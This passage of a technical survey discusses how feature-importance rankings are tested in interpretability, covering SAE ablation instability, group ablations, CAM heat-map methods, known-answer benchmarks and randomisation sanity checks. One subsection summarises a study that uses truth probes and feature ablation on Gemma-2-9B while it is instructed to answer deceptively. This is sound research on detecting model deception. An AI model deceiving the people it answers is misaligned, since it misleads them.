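A feature is usually active at many tokens, so researchers who ablate it at a single token have to choose one. They often choose the token where the feature is most active. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, points out that this token depends on the SAE. Two SAEs may have nearly the same feature but with its highest activation at different tokens, so a comparison of the two ablation effects also compares different places in the text.

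To measure this problem, Noël trained six SAEs on each of two small Gemma models. The six SAEs for each model started from the same random values, so a given feature meant roughly the same thing in each, but each differed in one training choice. On Gemma-2-2B, any two SAEs had a feature's highest activation at the same token for only 13.9% of features. Picking at random among the tokens where the feature was active would have given 3.5%. On Gemma-3-1B, the tokens matched for 11.3% of features.

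Noël then ablated the features and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. When each SAE used its own most active tokens, disagreement between SAEs about particular features accounted for 7.6% of the variance in effects on Gemma-2-2B and 11.9% on Gemma-3-1B. When all six SAEs used the same tokens, these shares fell to 0.0% and 2.4%. After running this control, Noël withdrew the conclusion in an earlier version of the paper that causal importance was not a property of the feature.

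The comparison covers only the 93 and 53 features that were active at a shared token in all six SAEs, so these features may be more stable than most. Even so, researchers who measure an effect at one token should report which token they used. None of the five published papers that Noël audited included this information.

Dividing each effect by the size of the intervention can also change which feature ranks higher. If removing a feature with an activation of 10 changes the output by 5, and removing one with an activation of 2 changes it by 2, the first feature has the larger total effect, but the second has the larger effect per unit of activation (1.0 against 0.5). The undivided effect is the right measure for an activation ranking meant to explain a particular prediction, because it reflects how active the feature was.

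### When the ablation ranking is itself unstable

These tests treat ablation as the standard for judging other rankings, but its results can depend on the particular SAE training run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same model and data from different random starting values. They ranked the features by zero ablation and looked for each one in the other runs, counting two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

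In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. One would expect the reverse, since the features a model depends on most should be the easiest to find again.

Delisle and Tan trace the problem to massive activations, extremely large values in a few positions of a model's activation vectors. In the middle layers they studied, these values caused 70% to 99.9% of all variation to lie along a single direction. An SAE can rebuild that direction with one feature or with several whose other components cancel. Suppose two features contribute (50, 50) and (50, −50), which add to (100, 0). Removing the second leaves (50, 50), so the ablation introduces a value of 50 in a dimension where the model had zero.

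They tested this explanation by removing only the part of each feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In the four models they tried, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage, so most of the apparent importance came from breaking the cancellation. Features that rebuild such a large signal are probably also very active, so an activation ranking and an ablation ranking could agree at the top for reasons that have little to do with the prediction.

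The problem occurs mostly at the top of the ranking, the part researchers usually report. It also varies between models. In Gemma-2-2B, 87% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, and in Gemma-2-9B, 92% did. Leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%.

To fix this, Delisle and Tan remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstructed activations afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an existing SAE, they got similar results by leaving out of the ranking the features that point partly along the dominant direction.

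## Switching off whole groups of features

Removing a single feature can overstate its importance if the removal disrupts interactions among several features, or understate it if another feature compensates. Removing the whole group at once avoids both errors, provided the group contains the features that interact. For SAE features, this means subtracting the sum of aᵢdᵢ over the group's members, where aᵢ is a feature's activation and dᵢ is its decoder direction.

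### How the makeup of a group affects the result

Group-CAM groups neighbouring channels, but there is no particular reason to expect their features to work together. FD-CAM groups similar channels, which tend to be substitutes for each other. Features that are active on the same inputs may be substitutes, all be necessary, or simply respond to the same prompt format. Features that share a label respond to related words, but one may raise the answer's logit while another lowers it.

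A small effect is ambiguous. If removing a group changes the logit margin by 0.1, its members may hardly matter, or one half may contribute +5 and the other −4.9. Removing the two halves separately would distinguish these cases.

Summed activation favours larger groups, and removing a larger group often changes the output more simply because it removes more features.

Switching off two groups with the same number of features and the same feature activations can change the model's activations by different amounts, because the features' directions may reinforce or oppose one another. Suppose two features contribute vectors of length 3 and 4. Removing both shifts the model's activations by 7 if the vectors point the same way, by 5 if they are at right angles, and by 1 if they point in opposite directions. A careful study reports the length of this combined change along with the number of features.

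### Comparing a group with matched random groups

To check that a group matters more than its size and activity would suggest, researchers can compare the effect of removing it with the effect of removing random groups that have the same number of features and similar activations. Matching on activation is essential because most SAE features are off at any given token. A group drawn at random from the whole SAE may contain no active features, in which case removing it changes nothing.

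One control group is not enough. Even with 20 control groups, a feature group with no special role has a 1 in 21 chance of having the largest effect. Testing several group sizes guards against reporting only the size at which the feature group looks best.

Researchers should also test the group on inputs they did not use to choose it. Suppose 1,000 features have no real effect, but measurement noise gives each an apparent effect with a standard deviation of 1. The ten features with the largest apparent effects will average about 2.7 on the inputs researchers used to choose them and about zero on new ones.

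Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran a test close to this design on Gemma-2-2B. They used four tasks in which the model has to follow a pattern in the prompt:

- Copying: a random sequence of words appears twice, and the model has to supply the word that followed it the first time.
- Labelling: the prompt gives arbitrary labels to certain trigger words.
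- Rules: the model completes statements about made-up categories.
- Translation: the model translates a word after seeing a few examples.

For each task, they collected every SAE feature active at the last token on at least 90% of the examples that also met a similar threshold within most prompt templates, so any two features in a group are active together on at least 80% of the examples. They removed each group at the last token, then did the same with 20 random groups of the same size and with similar activation frequency and strength. The model had answered every test example correctly before the removal. The table shows its accuracy afterwards for ReLU SAEs and for TopK SAEs, which limit how many features can be active at once.

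| Task | SAE | Features removed | Accuracy without the group | Average accuracy without a random group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | ReLU | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
| Copying | TopK | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Labelling | ReLU | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| Labelling | TopK | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Rules | ReLU | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| Rules | TopK | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translation | ReLU | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |
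| Translation | TopK | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

In all eight cases, and in four more with a third type of SAE, accuracy with the selected group switched off was more than four standard deviations below the average with random groups switched off. The random groups were about as active as the selected ones, so activation strength alone does not explain the difference.

The match cannot be perfect, however. The selected group contains every feature that passed the thresholds, so if Hoang and colleagues measured activation frequency on the same task, the control features must have fallen short of at least one threshold. Removing a feature can't change the answer on examples where it is off, so the mismatch might explain part of the gap, but the difference between 18.4% and 93.6% is probably too large for it to explain fully.

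The results also don't show which features in a group matter, and Hoang and colleagues note that some may be individually unnecessary. A group's importance also depends partly on how the SAE divides the model's activations into features. On the same model and task, removing five features reduced copying accuracy to 65.1% with one type of SAE and to 95.7% with another.

Accuracy is a sensible output to measure for these tasks. When Hoang and colleagues removed single features on many prompts, the logit changes usually varied from prompt to prompt, especially for features associated with copying and rule-following. A feature that helps the model copy a word supports a different word each time, so its average effect on any one word's logit could be close to zero.

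### Sets chosen by attribution and by association

Guo and colleagues compared six rules for choosing a set of features. For a given task, they chose the same number of features with every rule, up to ten. With five of the rules, they chose the set using four fifths of the prompts, then removed those features on the remaining fifth. For the sixth rule, FDFI, they used separate prompts. FDFI is the association test from the Turkish-language example, and it accounts for dependence between features.

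The attribution rule picked the set with the largest total estimated effect. The others ranked features by:

- the correlation between a feature's average activation on a prompt and the log-probability of the right answer;
- a rank test that compares activations on the prompts where the right answer was most and least probable;
- the difference in average activation between those two sets of prompts;
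- the slope of a linear probe at the last token;
- the FDFI statistic.

The comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. For each set, Guo and colleagues averaged the change in the correct answer's log-probability over the held-out prompts, took the absolute value, and expressed it in standard deviations. The table shows how much larger this effect was for attribution sets.

| Compared with sets chosen by | Average lead of attribution sets | 95% interval | Combinations in which attribution led |
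|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.949 | 0.292 to 2.147 | 28 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.933 | 0.277 to 2.121 | 28 of 28 |
| Difference in average activation | 0.724 | 0.061 to 1.795 | 24 of 28 |
| Probe slope | 1.058 | 0.371 to 2.304 | 28 of 28 |
| FDFI | 0.492 | −0.179 to 1.441 | 23 of 28 |

On GPT-2, removing the attribution sets had an average effect of 0.467, compared with 0.013 for the probe-slope sets. Removing the probe-slope sets also changed the activations least, probably because they included features that were rarely active on new prompts. But when Guo and colleagues divided each effect by the size of the change in activations, attribution still beat correlation, the rank test and the probe slope on every model.

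The averages in the table are heavily influenced by Gemma-2-9B, where attribution's lead over the other rules ranged from 1.380 to 2.137. On the other three models, its lead never exceeded 0.506. On Gemma-2-2B, attribution was level with the difference in average activation and trailed FDFI by 0.209.

The test also favours the attribution rule, which maximises an estimate of the same average effect that the test measures and so selects features that all push the answer in the same direction. The other rules rank features by the strength of an association and ignore its sign, so they may select one feature that raises the answer's log-probability by 2 and another that lowers it by 2. Removing both would leave the log-probability unchanged, even though each feature matters. Some of attribution's advantage may therefore come from avoiding this cancellation. Guo and colleagues could check this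 by splitting each of the other sets by the direction of its features' effects and removing the two parts separately.

They also designed the comparison after seeing their overall results but before running it. None of the six rules ranks features by activation level on a single input, so the comparison does not test activation rankings directly.

### Sets chosen with the help of a probe

*Decodability is Not Causality* also compares sets of equal size, this time using a probe that predicts from Gemma-2-9B's activations whether a statement is true. The researchers gave the model factual statements and told it to answer deceptively, then removed 16 features at a time and recorded how often the answer changed between "True" and "False".

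The researchers ranked features by probe alignment and by gradient sensitivity. Probe alignment is |w·dᵢ|, where w is the probe's weight vector and dᵢ is the feature's direction. Gradient sensitivity is the average size of the gradient of the margin between "True" and "False" with respect to the feature's activation. A "shared" set contains features that rank high on both measures. To find an activation-aware set, the researchers trained a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from a few features, aiming to select those with the largest contributions, aᵢ(w·dᵢ), where aᵢ is the feature's activation.

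| Set of 16 features | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the changed answers do not come from a general breakdown. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the order of the groups. Switching off the probe-aligned set removed 13.9% of the activation vector's length and switching off the shared set removed only 5.7%, yet the shared set changed twice as many answers.

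Choosing the set by activation as well as the probe's weights nearly tripled its effect. CAM makes a similar change when it multiplies classifier weights by activations. The result suggests that activation is useful when combined with a measure of what a feature does. The study did not include a set chosen by activation alone.

The weak result for gradient sensitivity doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, because their attribution multiplies the gradient by the change in activation. Gradient sensitivity leaves out the activation, so a feature that is always off can rank first even though removing it does nothing. It also ignores the gradient's sign, so the effects of features in the set can cancel each other out.

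The researchers attribute the shared set's success to features that are both active and aligned with the probe, but neither ranking used to form that set includes activation. The low figure for random features is also a weak baseline, because they matched the random set only for size and most of its features were probably inactive. The comparisons between the other sets are more informative.

When the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, switching off the shared features changed 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number of probe-aligned features outside the shared set and 1.0% for random features. The order held, although the gap between the first two groups was fairly small.

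As the researchers removed shared features in order of importance, the proportion of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features, then fell to 10% at 126. The average margin in favour of "True" fell from 2.28 to 0.10 and then recovered to 1.87, because the last 30 features had been lowering the margin. Testing only the full group would have made it look much less important than its first 96 features. These results come from one layer of one model on one task.

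### Features that jointly rebuild one direction

Members of a group can also depend on one another because of how the SAE learned them. The unstable ablation rankings described earlier come from features that together reconstruct one dominant direction. Delisle and Tan call these tiles. Each of the ten models they examined had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use. At most 2.6% of a model's tiles recurred in another run, although tiles accounted for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect.

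Activation and single ablation can both overrate features that partly cancel each other. Suppose an SAE reconstructs a signal of 100 along a direction v using two features whose directions lie on either side of v at an angle θ. Each needs an activation of 100/(2 cos θ), or about 288 at 80°, and their components perpendicular to v cancel. Removing both features removes the signal of 100 and causes no perpendicular error. Removing only one leaves a perpendicular error of about 284, in a direction where the model had no signal.

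The pair would therefore rank high by activation and by single ablation, mostly because of how this SAE happened to split the signal. Another training run can easily produce a different pair, because any angle below 90° gives an equally exact reconstruction and the sideways parts can point in many directions.

Delisle and Tan compared removing the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B one at a time with removing them together. For each feature, they removed the whole contribution, only the part along the dominant direction, or only the rest. The table shows the increase in the model's loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct next token).

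| Part removed | Features removed one at a time, effects added up | All 50 removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Whole contribution | 5.504 | 5.652 |
| Part along the dominant direction | 0.276 | 4.433 |
| The rest | 5.072 | 1.982 |

The totals for whole contributions are almost equal, but for different reasons. Removing one feature at a time causes damage by breaking the cancellation, while removing all 50 causes damage mostly by removing the dominant direction, which the model's output depends on. A researcher who compared only the first row might conclude that the features act independently.

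In GPT-2, the effects of removing the top 50 features one at a time add up to 4.834. But jointly removing 455 features that lean towards the dominant direction, including nearly all of the top 50, raises the loss by only 2.385.

To check a group for cancellation, Delisle and Tan add up the squared lengths of the members' contributions outside the dominant direction, then divide by the squared length of their sum. Unrelated contributions give a ratio of about 1, and random groups scored 0.89 to 0.99. Groups that lean towards the dominant direction scored from 1.93 in Gemma-2-9B to 456.6 in Qwen-2.5-7B. A high ratio is a reason not to interpret single ablations within that group.

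Other ways of ranking the features have the same problem. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred when Delisle and Tan ranked them by zero ablation, 4.0% by mean ablation, 12.5% by activation times gradient, and 7.0% by integrated gradients. When they replaced each active feature's value with another value it takes when active, 83.0% recurred in GPT-2, but only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

Delisle and Tan's main correction is to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE, but changing the training objective can also work. In the example above, the two features at 80° have a combined activation of 576, whereas a single feature along v has an activation of only 100. A penalty on large activations therefore favours the single feature. Adding one to GPT-2's SAE raised the share of features that recur from 6.4% to 94.9%, while the number of active features and the reconstruction error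 changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore describe the same model about equally well and still produce very different importance rankings.

Much of the apparent importance disappeared when Delisle and Tan left features that lean towards the dominant direction out of GPT-2's ranking. The average effect of the top 50 fell from 0.0966 to 0.0130. The new top features were more useful for controlling the model, though. The researchers picked five features from each ranking and tried to use them to switch the model's verb between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, without affecting it when another noun changed. The success rate rose from 0% to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Most attempts still failed, so a feature that recurs reliably does not necessarily give good control over the model's behaviour.

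A group may also be more stable than its members. Delisle and Tan compared the spaces spanned by the leaning groups in different training runs, on a scale where 1 means the spaces coincide. The overlap in Qwen-2.5-7B was 0.358, compared with 0.041 for random spaces. In GPT-2 it was 0.683, only slightly above the 0.592 for random spaces.

*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) offers a more direct test for image encoders. It compares the effect of removing a feature with the effect of removing its match in a second SAE. Since a feature in one SAE may correspond to several in another, it also tries replacements built from several features. A match passes if the squared difference between the two effects is at most a quarter of the first effect's squared size, so a match whose removal has half the effect in the same direction just passes. Comparing effects is closer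 to the purpose of an importance ranking than comparing the features' directions.

### Groups with a shared meaning

A group of features is most useful to human readers when it has a name. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group features using their descriptions. The groups were as interpretable as those made by people, and on questions about capitals, the method found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The groups are therefore plausible and match the expected steps, but testing their importance would require an intervention.

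Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by their activations on several related prompts. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that approximates the computations of a model's feed-forward layers. One feature was most active on "is" in the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", but on other prompts it was most active on whichever word came just before "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". The Dallas prompt alone might have suggested that the feature detects the word "is". For that prompt, they placed 458 of 1,182 features into eight named groups.

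When the method first appeared, causal tests were only planned. A June 2026 version of the paper reports 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. In one example, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the feature groups for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model now named the second state's capital. One control used the same number of random features from the same layers. Another used the most influential features in the graph, up to the same total influence as the groups.

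The named groups produced the intended answer for 72.8% of pairs of states, compared with 0.7% for random features and 4.2% for the most influential features. On questions about book authors, the figures were 77.8%, 0.0% and 4.4%. The named groups did less well on company founders (41.7%, against 7.6% for random features) and painters (18.9%, against 1.1%).

This is good evidence that the named features can steer the model towards a particular answer. It is weaker evidence that the original answer depended on them, because the test amplifies features well beyond their normal activations. In three of the four subjects, the random features suppressed the original answer more than the named groups did. Amplifying random features may disrupt the model, so removing the groups without amplifying anything would be a better test of their importance.

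The comparison also doesn't show that Birardi and Paulo drew the boundaries between groups correctly, since the random features all came from outside the named groups. Shuffling the same features among the groups would test those boundaries. Using more groups was not always better. For states, intervening on the city, state and capital groups together worked best for only 15% of pairs, and using fewer groups worked better for the other successful pairs.

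*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) proposes a test for image classifiers that doesn't require removing any features. The methods it examines describe an image with concepts, each of which is a direction in the network's activations and therefore a weighted group of channels. Each concept has a value pₖ for the image and an importance αₖ for each class. The test computes Σₖ αₖpₖ for every class and compares the results with the network's actual outputs. For example, if two concepts have values of 4 and 2 and importances of 0.5 and 1.5 for a class, the predicted output for that class is 5.

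They avoid removing concepts because deleting one may disturb others, and because removal produces unusual activations, on which a network can behave unpredictably. The second objection is weaker for concepts removed at the final layer, where they run their own test, because a linear layer treats usual and unusual activations alike.

Kumar and Ahuja checked their measure by replacing the correct concept importances with random ones. An older measure still gave a perfect score because it doesn't use the importances. Another older measure trains a small network to rebuild the activations from the concepts, and in one version it matched the model's top class 97.6% of the time even when the concepts were random. With Kumar and Ahuja's measure, agreement on the top class was still 97.5% with random importances, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs fell from 1.00 to 0.13.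 An explanation can therefore reproduce the model's top answer almost every time even when its ranking of concepts is random.

Many visually convincing explanations were unfaithful by their measure. It scores each explanation as a whole, so a poor result doesn't show which concepts are in the wrong order.

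## Experiments in which the right answer is known

When a ranking disagrees with an ablation or a deletion curve, either the ranking or the test may be at fault. On breast scans, for example, Grad-CAM looked no better than a random order when the test used black patches, but much better when it used attention masking. To find out which is at fault, some researchers build cases in which they know the right answer beforehand. They may cut part of the input off from the output, so that its importance is exactly zero. They may also add or remove evidence themselves, as in CAR-MIL's synthetic slides of handwritten digits, or scramble the network, so that any map of what it learned has to change.

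### A part of the image that the network cannot see

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, prevented a network from using the bottom of its images and checked whether heat maps still highlighted that region. They began with a proof about a small network. The network has one convolutional layer with V filters, each producing one channel, followed by a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each small square, and a single linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights to zero for the lower half of the pooled grid, so values there can't affect the output. They drew the filters and the remaining weights at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation τ.

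If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at any location is at least

((V − 20)/√V) × √(h′w′/16π) × τ²‖m‖/(hw).

Here h and w are the height and width of each channel's grid, h′ and w′ are its height and width after pooling, and m is the patch of the image that the filters are applied to at that location. ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values. With more than 20 filters, the expected value is therefore positive wherever the patch is not completely black, even in the half of the image that the network cannot use.

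This happens because Grad-CAM averages gradients. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 in the visible half and 5 in the unseen half, with gradients of 2 and 0. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives the two halves values of 3 and 5 and ranks the unseen half first. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, so it gives them values of 6 and 0.

The theorem is weaker than it sounds in one respect, because about half of these random networks would not highlight a given unseen location at all. The random weights average zero, so the value at each location before the final ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive. The expected value is positive only because the ReLU sets negative values to zero. The threshold of 20 filters comes from an inequality used in the proof, and the exact expected value is positive with any number of filters.

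The proof also implies, though the theorem does not state, that the expected value depends on the patch only through ‖m‖, whichever half the patch is in. Averaged over random networks, Grad-CAM therefore ranks patches by brightness, whether or not the network can use them.

The theorem covers only untrained networks with one linear layer after pooling. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and they also tested a realistic trained network.

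The experiment used VGG16, a standard image classifier, with its last pooling step removed. The final grid had 14 rows, and all weights leading out of the bottom nine were permanently set to zero. Cells in the top five rows also respond to some pixels below their own part of the image, so the region that cannot affect the output is smaller than the masked part of the grid. It covers the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image. After training on ImageNet, the network's top five guesses included the right class for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

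Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 pictures, with one picture per animal class in each set. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top of one photograph to the bottom of another of the same kind of animal. For STACK-GEN, they had an image generator draw one animal stacked on top of another of its kind, and cropped the picture so the lower animal was mostly in the unseen region. A method that highlights animal features whether or not the network uses them should highlight both animals.

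A map's score is the square root of the sum of its squared values in the unseen region, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. The table shows the average score multiplied by 100. On this scale, a correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score 49.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
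| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

Eigen-CAM is the closest of these methods to ranking by raw activation, because it maps the main pattern in the activations regardless of class. It scored slightly worse than a uniform map. Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM set their weights by intervening on the image or the channel, yet they did only slightly better than Grad-CAM. Measuring a channel's effect accurately does not prevent the error, because these methods apply the weight to the whole channel, including the part that the network does not use.

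The error is moderate for most methods. A score of 22.7 means that the unseen region accounts for about 5% of the map's total squared value, so most of the highlighting is in the part the network can see. The scores don't measure how often the unseen animal outranked a region that mattered.

HiResCAM avoids this error because the gradient is zero at every cell that cannot affect the output. This is true in any network, so the result does not show that HiResCAM ranks the remaining regions correctly. But its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% cannot affect the output. The pixels in between can affect it through cells higher up. The zeros are correct for the cells, but they become misleading when HiResCAM enlarges the grid to the size of the image.

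### Grids of separate photographs

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) had earlier used a similar idea to improve a test called the grid pointing game. Researchers arrange photographs of different classes in a grid, usually two by two, and ask for a map of one class. The score is the share of the map's positive values that falls in the photograph of that class. A uniform map scores 25% on a two-by-two grid.

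A low score does not prove that the map is wrong, because the network receives the whole grid as input. If two of the photographs show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the network's score for the first dog's breed, in which case a faithful map would highlight both.

Rao and colleagues removed this doubt with a version called DiFull. They passed each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gave it its own classifier, so the other three photographs could not affect the result. They also put two photographs of the same class in opposite corners. They made 2,000 maps with each method for each of two networks, VGG11 and ResNet18.

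At the last convolutional layer, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM assigned importance to both photographs of the class, although only one could have influenced the output. LayerCAM, which weights each location by its own gradient, did not make this error.

Guided backpropagation and other gradient-based methods were almost perfect on DiFull. But when Rao and colleagues applied these methods to the input pixels in the ordinary grid game, the positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. The methods succeed on DiFull because disconnected photographs have zero gradients, so their success there is poor evidence that they rank connected regions well.

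DiFull also cannot test the ranking within a photograph, because nobody knows which parts of the dog the network used.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), an extended version of the study, keeps the disconnected tests. *DAVE* (2026) uses the ordinary grid game to evaluate maps for vision transformers on 500 grids. The ordinary game is easier to run on an existing network, but it does not show whether highlighting outside the right photograph is an error.

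### Checking the tests themselves

In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) used known answers to find out which tests of heat maps are reliable. They drew filled and empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. All six kinds appear on the same range of backgrounds, so the background does not help identify the shape. The networks they trained reached about 99% accuracy.

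They treated the pixels of the shape as the right answer and measured how closely each map matched them. They then checked how well common tests, which do not use the right answer, predicted this match.

Average Drop, a widely used test, did worst on this dataset and on a second synthetic one, which consists of artificial birds with removable parts. The test multiplies the image by the map and records how far the network's confidence falls. It did badly partly because a map that highlights everything leaves the image unchanged, so confidence does not fall and the map gets a perfect score. Ahmed and Syfullah's comparison of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on hands rests partly on this kind of test.

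ROAD, which uses more natural replacements, was more reliable. It gave low scores to three deliberately useless maps, including one of random values. Average Drop scored one of the three, an almost uniform map, about the same as real methods.

The right answer is less certain here than for a disconnected region. High accuracy shows that the network uses the shape, but not how much of it. A network might recognise a triangle from one corner, and a faithful map would then highlight only that corner and score lower for leaving out the rest.

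### Sentences with one edit

Xie and Al-Moubayed created known answers for a language model by editing sentences. Their attribution scores had poorly predicted the effects of interventions on GPT-2's SAE features, and either the scores or the measurements could have been responsible. They therefore made 100 pairs of sentences that differ by a single edit, either deleting a sentence's only emotional word or adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence.

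They first checked that their measure of GPT-2's behaviour, the margin between "wonderful" and "awful", responds to such edits. It moved in the expected direction for 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, compared with 50% expected by chance. The measure is therefore usable but noisy, which limits how well any score could match it.

They then tested whether attribution scores pick out the features whose activations the edit changed. The table shows the probability that a feature whose activation changed has a higher score than a randomly chosen feature whose activation did not. Random scores would give 0.5.

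| Edit | SHAP for the sentence | SHAP averaged over many sentences | Probe weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment inserted | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| Sentiment deleted | 0.520 | 0.509 | 0.503 |

The scores recovered inserted sentiment well but recovered deleted sentiment barely better than chance. A sentence's SHAP scores also correlated more strongly with the effects of ablating features for insertions (0.536) than for deletions (0.254). The behavioural measure cannot easily explain this gap, because it responded to deletions slightly more often than to insertions.

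Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that deleting a word changes many features by amounts too small to detect. A simpler possible explanation is that the features that responded to the deleted word are off in the edited sentence, which is the one they scored when comparing scores with ablation effects. If the recovery test used the same scores, there would be little left to detect. A ranking by activation would have the same problem. Scoring the original sentence, where those features are still active, would test this explanation.

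The success on insertions is also limited. Averaged scores did as well as scores for the particular sentence, so the method may simply identify features that respond to sentiment in general. The known answer is a list of features that changed, some of which may not have affected GPT-2's output.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed a test that works on any trained network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the network's weights with random values layer by layer, starting nearest the output, and compared the new map with the original after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same throughout cannot be explaining it.

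Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps changed when the network was scrambled. Maps made with guided backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, did not, however much of the network was scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues found that such maps looked strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. A map can therefore trace a bird neatly and convince a viewer without depending on what the classifier learned about birds.

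A second version of the test compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. Grad-CAM maps changed here too, and were more fragmented for the network trained on shuffled labels.

Passing these tests proves little, since Grad-CAM passes even though it highlights regions that the network cannot use. Random noise also passes because it produces a different map every time. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove that uninformative noise scores very well on a similarity measure often used for this comparison. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

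A poor result also needs careful interpretation, especially when researchers have scrambled only the upper layers. Binder and colleagues found that guided backpropagation scored worse than gradient maps on scrambling but clearly better when they blurred the highlighted regions. Djoumessi and Berens also found that guided backpropagation worked well for choosing which squares of a retinal photograph to cover.

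This is partly because large activations tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations that feed into one unit, where every activation in the first group is at least K times as large as any in the second. Suppose the groups are the same size and K is 10. If random weights give the first group a positive total contribution, the chance that the second group's contribution is larger is at most about 3%. A map faithful to the scrambled network would therefore still highlight many of the same places. Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether a map responds to scrambling, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

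A ranking by raw activation does not use the weights of the layers above the measured one, so scrambling those layers cannot change the ranking, and no experiment is needed to show this.

The result can also depend on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) fully scrambled a small vision transformer and compared its built-in map before and after. The two maps were nearly identical by cosine similarity (0.963), but the overlap between their top tenths of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give. Two smooth maps with only positive values can have a high cosine similarity while ranking the patches differently, so rank measures are better for testing rankings. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses rank correlation and a comparison of edge directions, and leaves out the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised.

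### LayerCAM finds tumours even with a random classifier

Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, compared their method with eight existing ones on brain scans with tumours. They measured how often the brightest point of each map fell inside the tumour. They also replaced the final classifier's weights with random values, left the rest of the network unchanged, and calculated the rank correlation between the old and new maps. The table shows five of the existing methods.

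| Method | Brightest point inside the tumour | Correlation after scrambling the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 30.7% | 0.920 |
| HiResCAM | 25.4% | 0.265 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 23.6% | 0.683 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.9% | 0.330 |
| Eigen-CAM | 12.2% | 1.000 |

LayerCAM located tumours better than any other existing method, but its map hardly changed when the network could no longer classify anything. Its success at finding tumours is therefore poor evidence that it shows what the classifier relies on. A tumour may stand out in the activations regardless of how the classifier uses them.

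This probably follows from LayerCAM's formula, which sets negative gradients to zero and multiplies the remaining gradients by the activations. With random classifier weights, many channels at each location still have positive gradients, so the sum stays close to a map of total activation. In HiResCAM, positive and negative products can cancel, and the map changes much more.

Binder and colleagues' argument predicts some similarity, since the layers below the classifier were intact. But it does not easily explain why LayerCAM's correlation was 0.920 when Grad-CAM's and HiResCAM's fell to about 0.3 on the same network. The correlations come from 60 images and five random draws, and LayerCAM's varied little between draws. LayerCAM did best at finding the target, but on ordinary photographs its brightest point fell inside the object less often than Grad-CAM's (84.8% against 89.0%).

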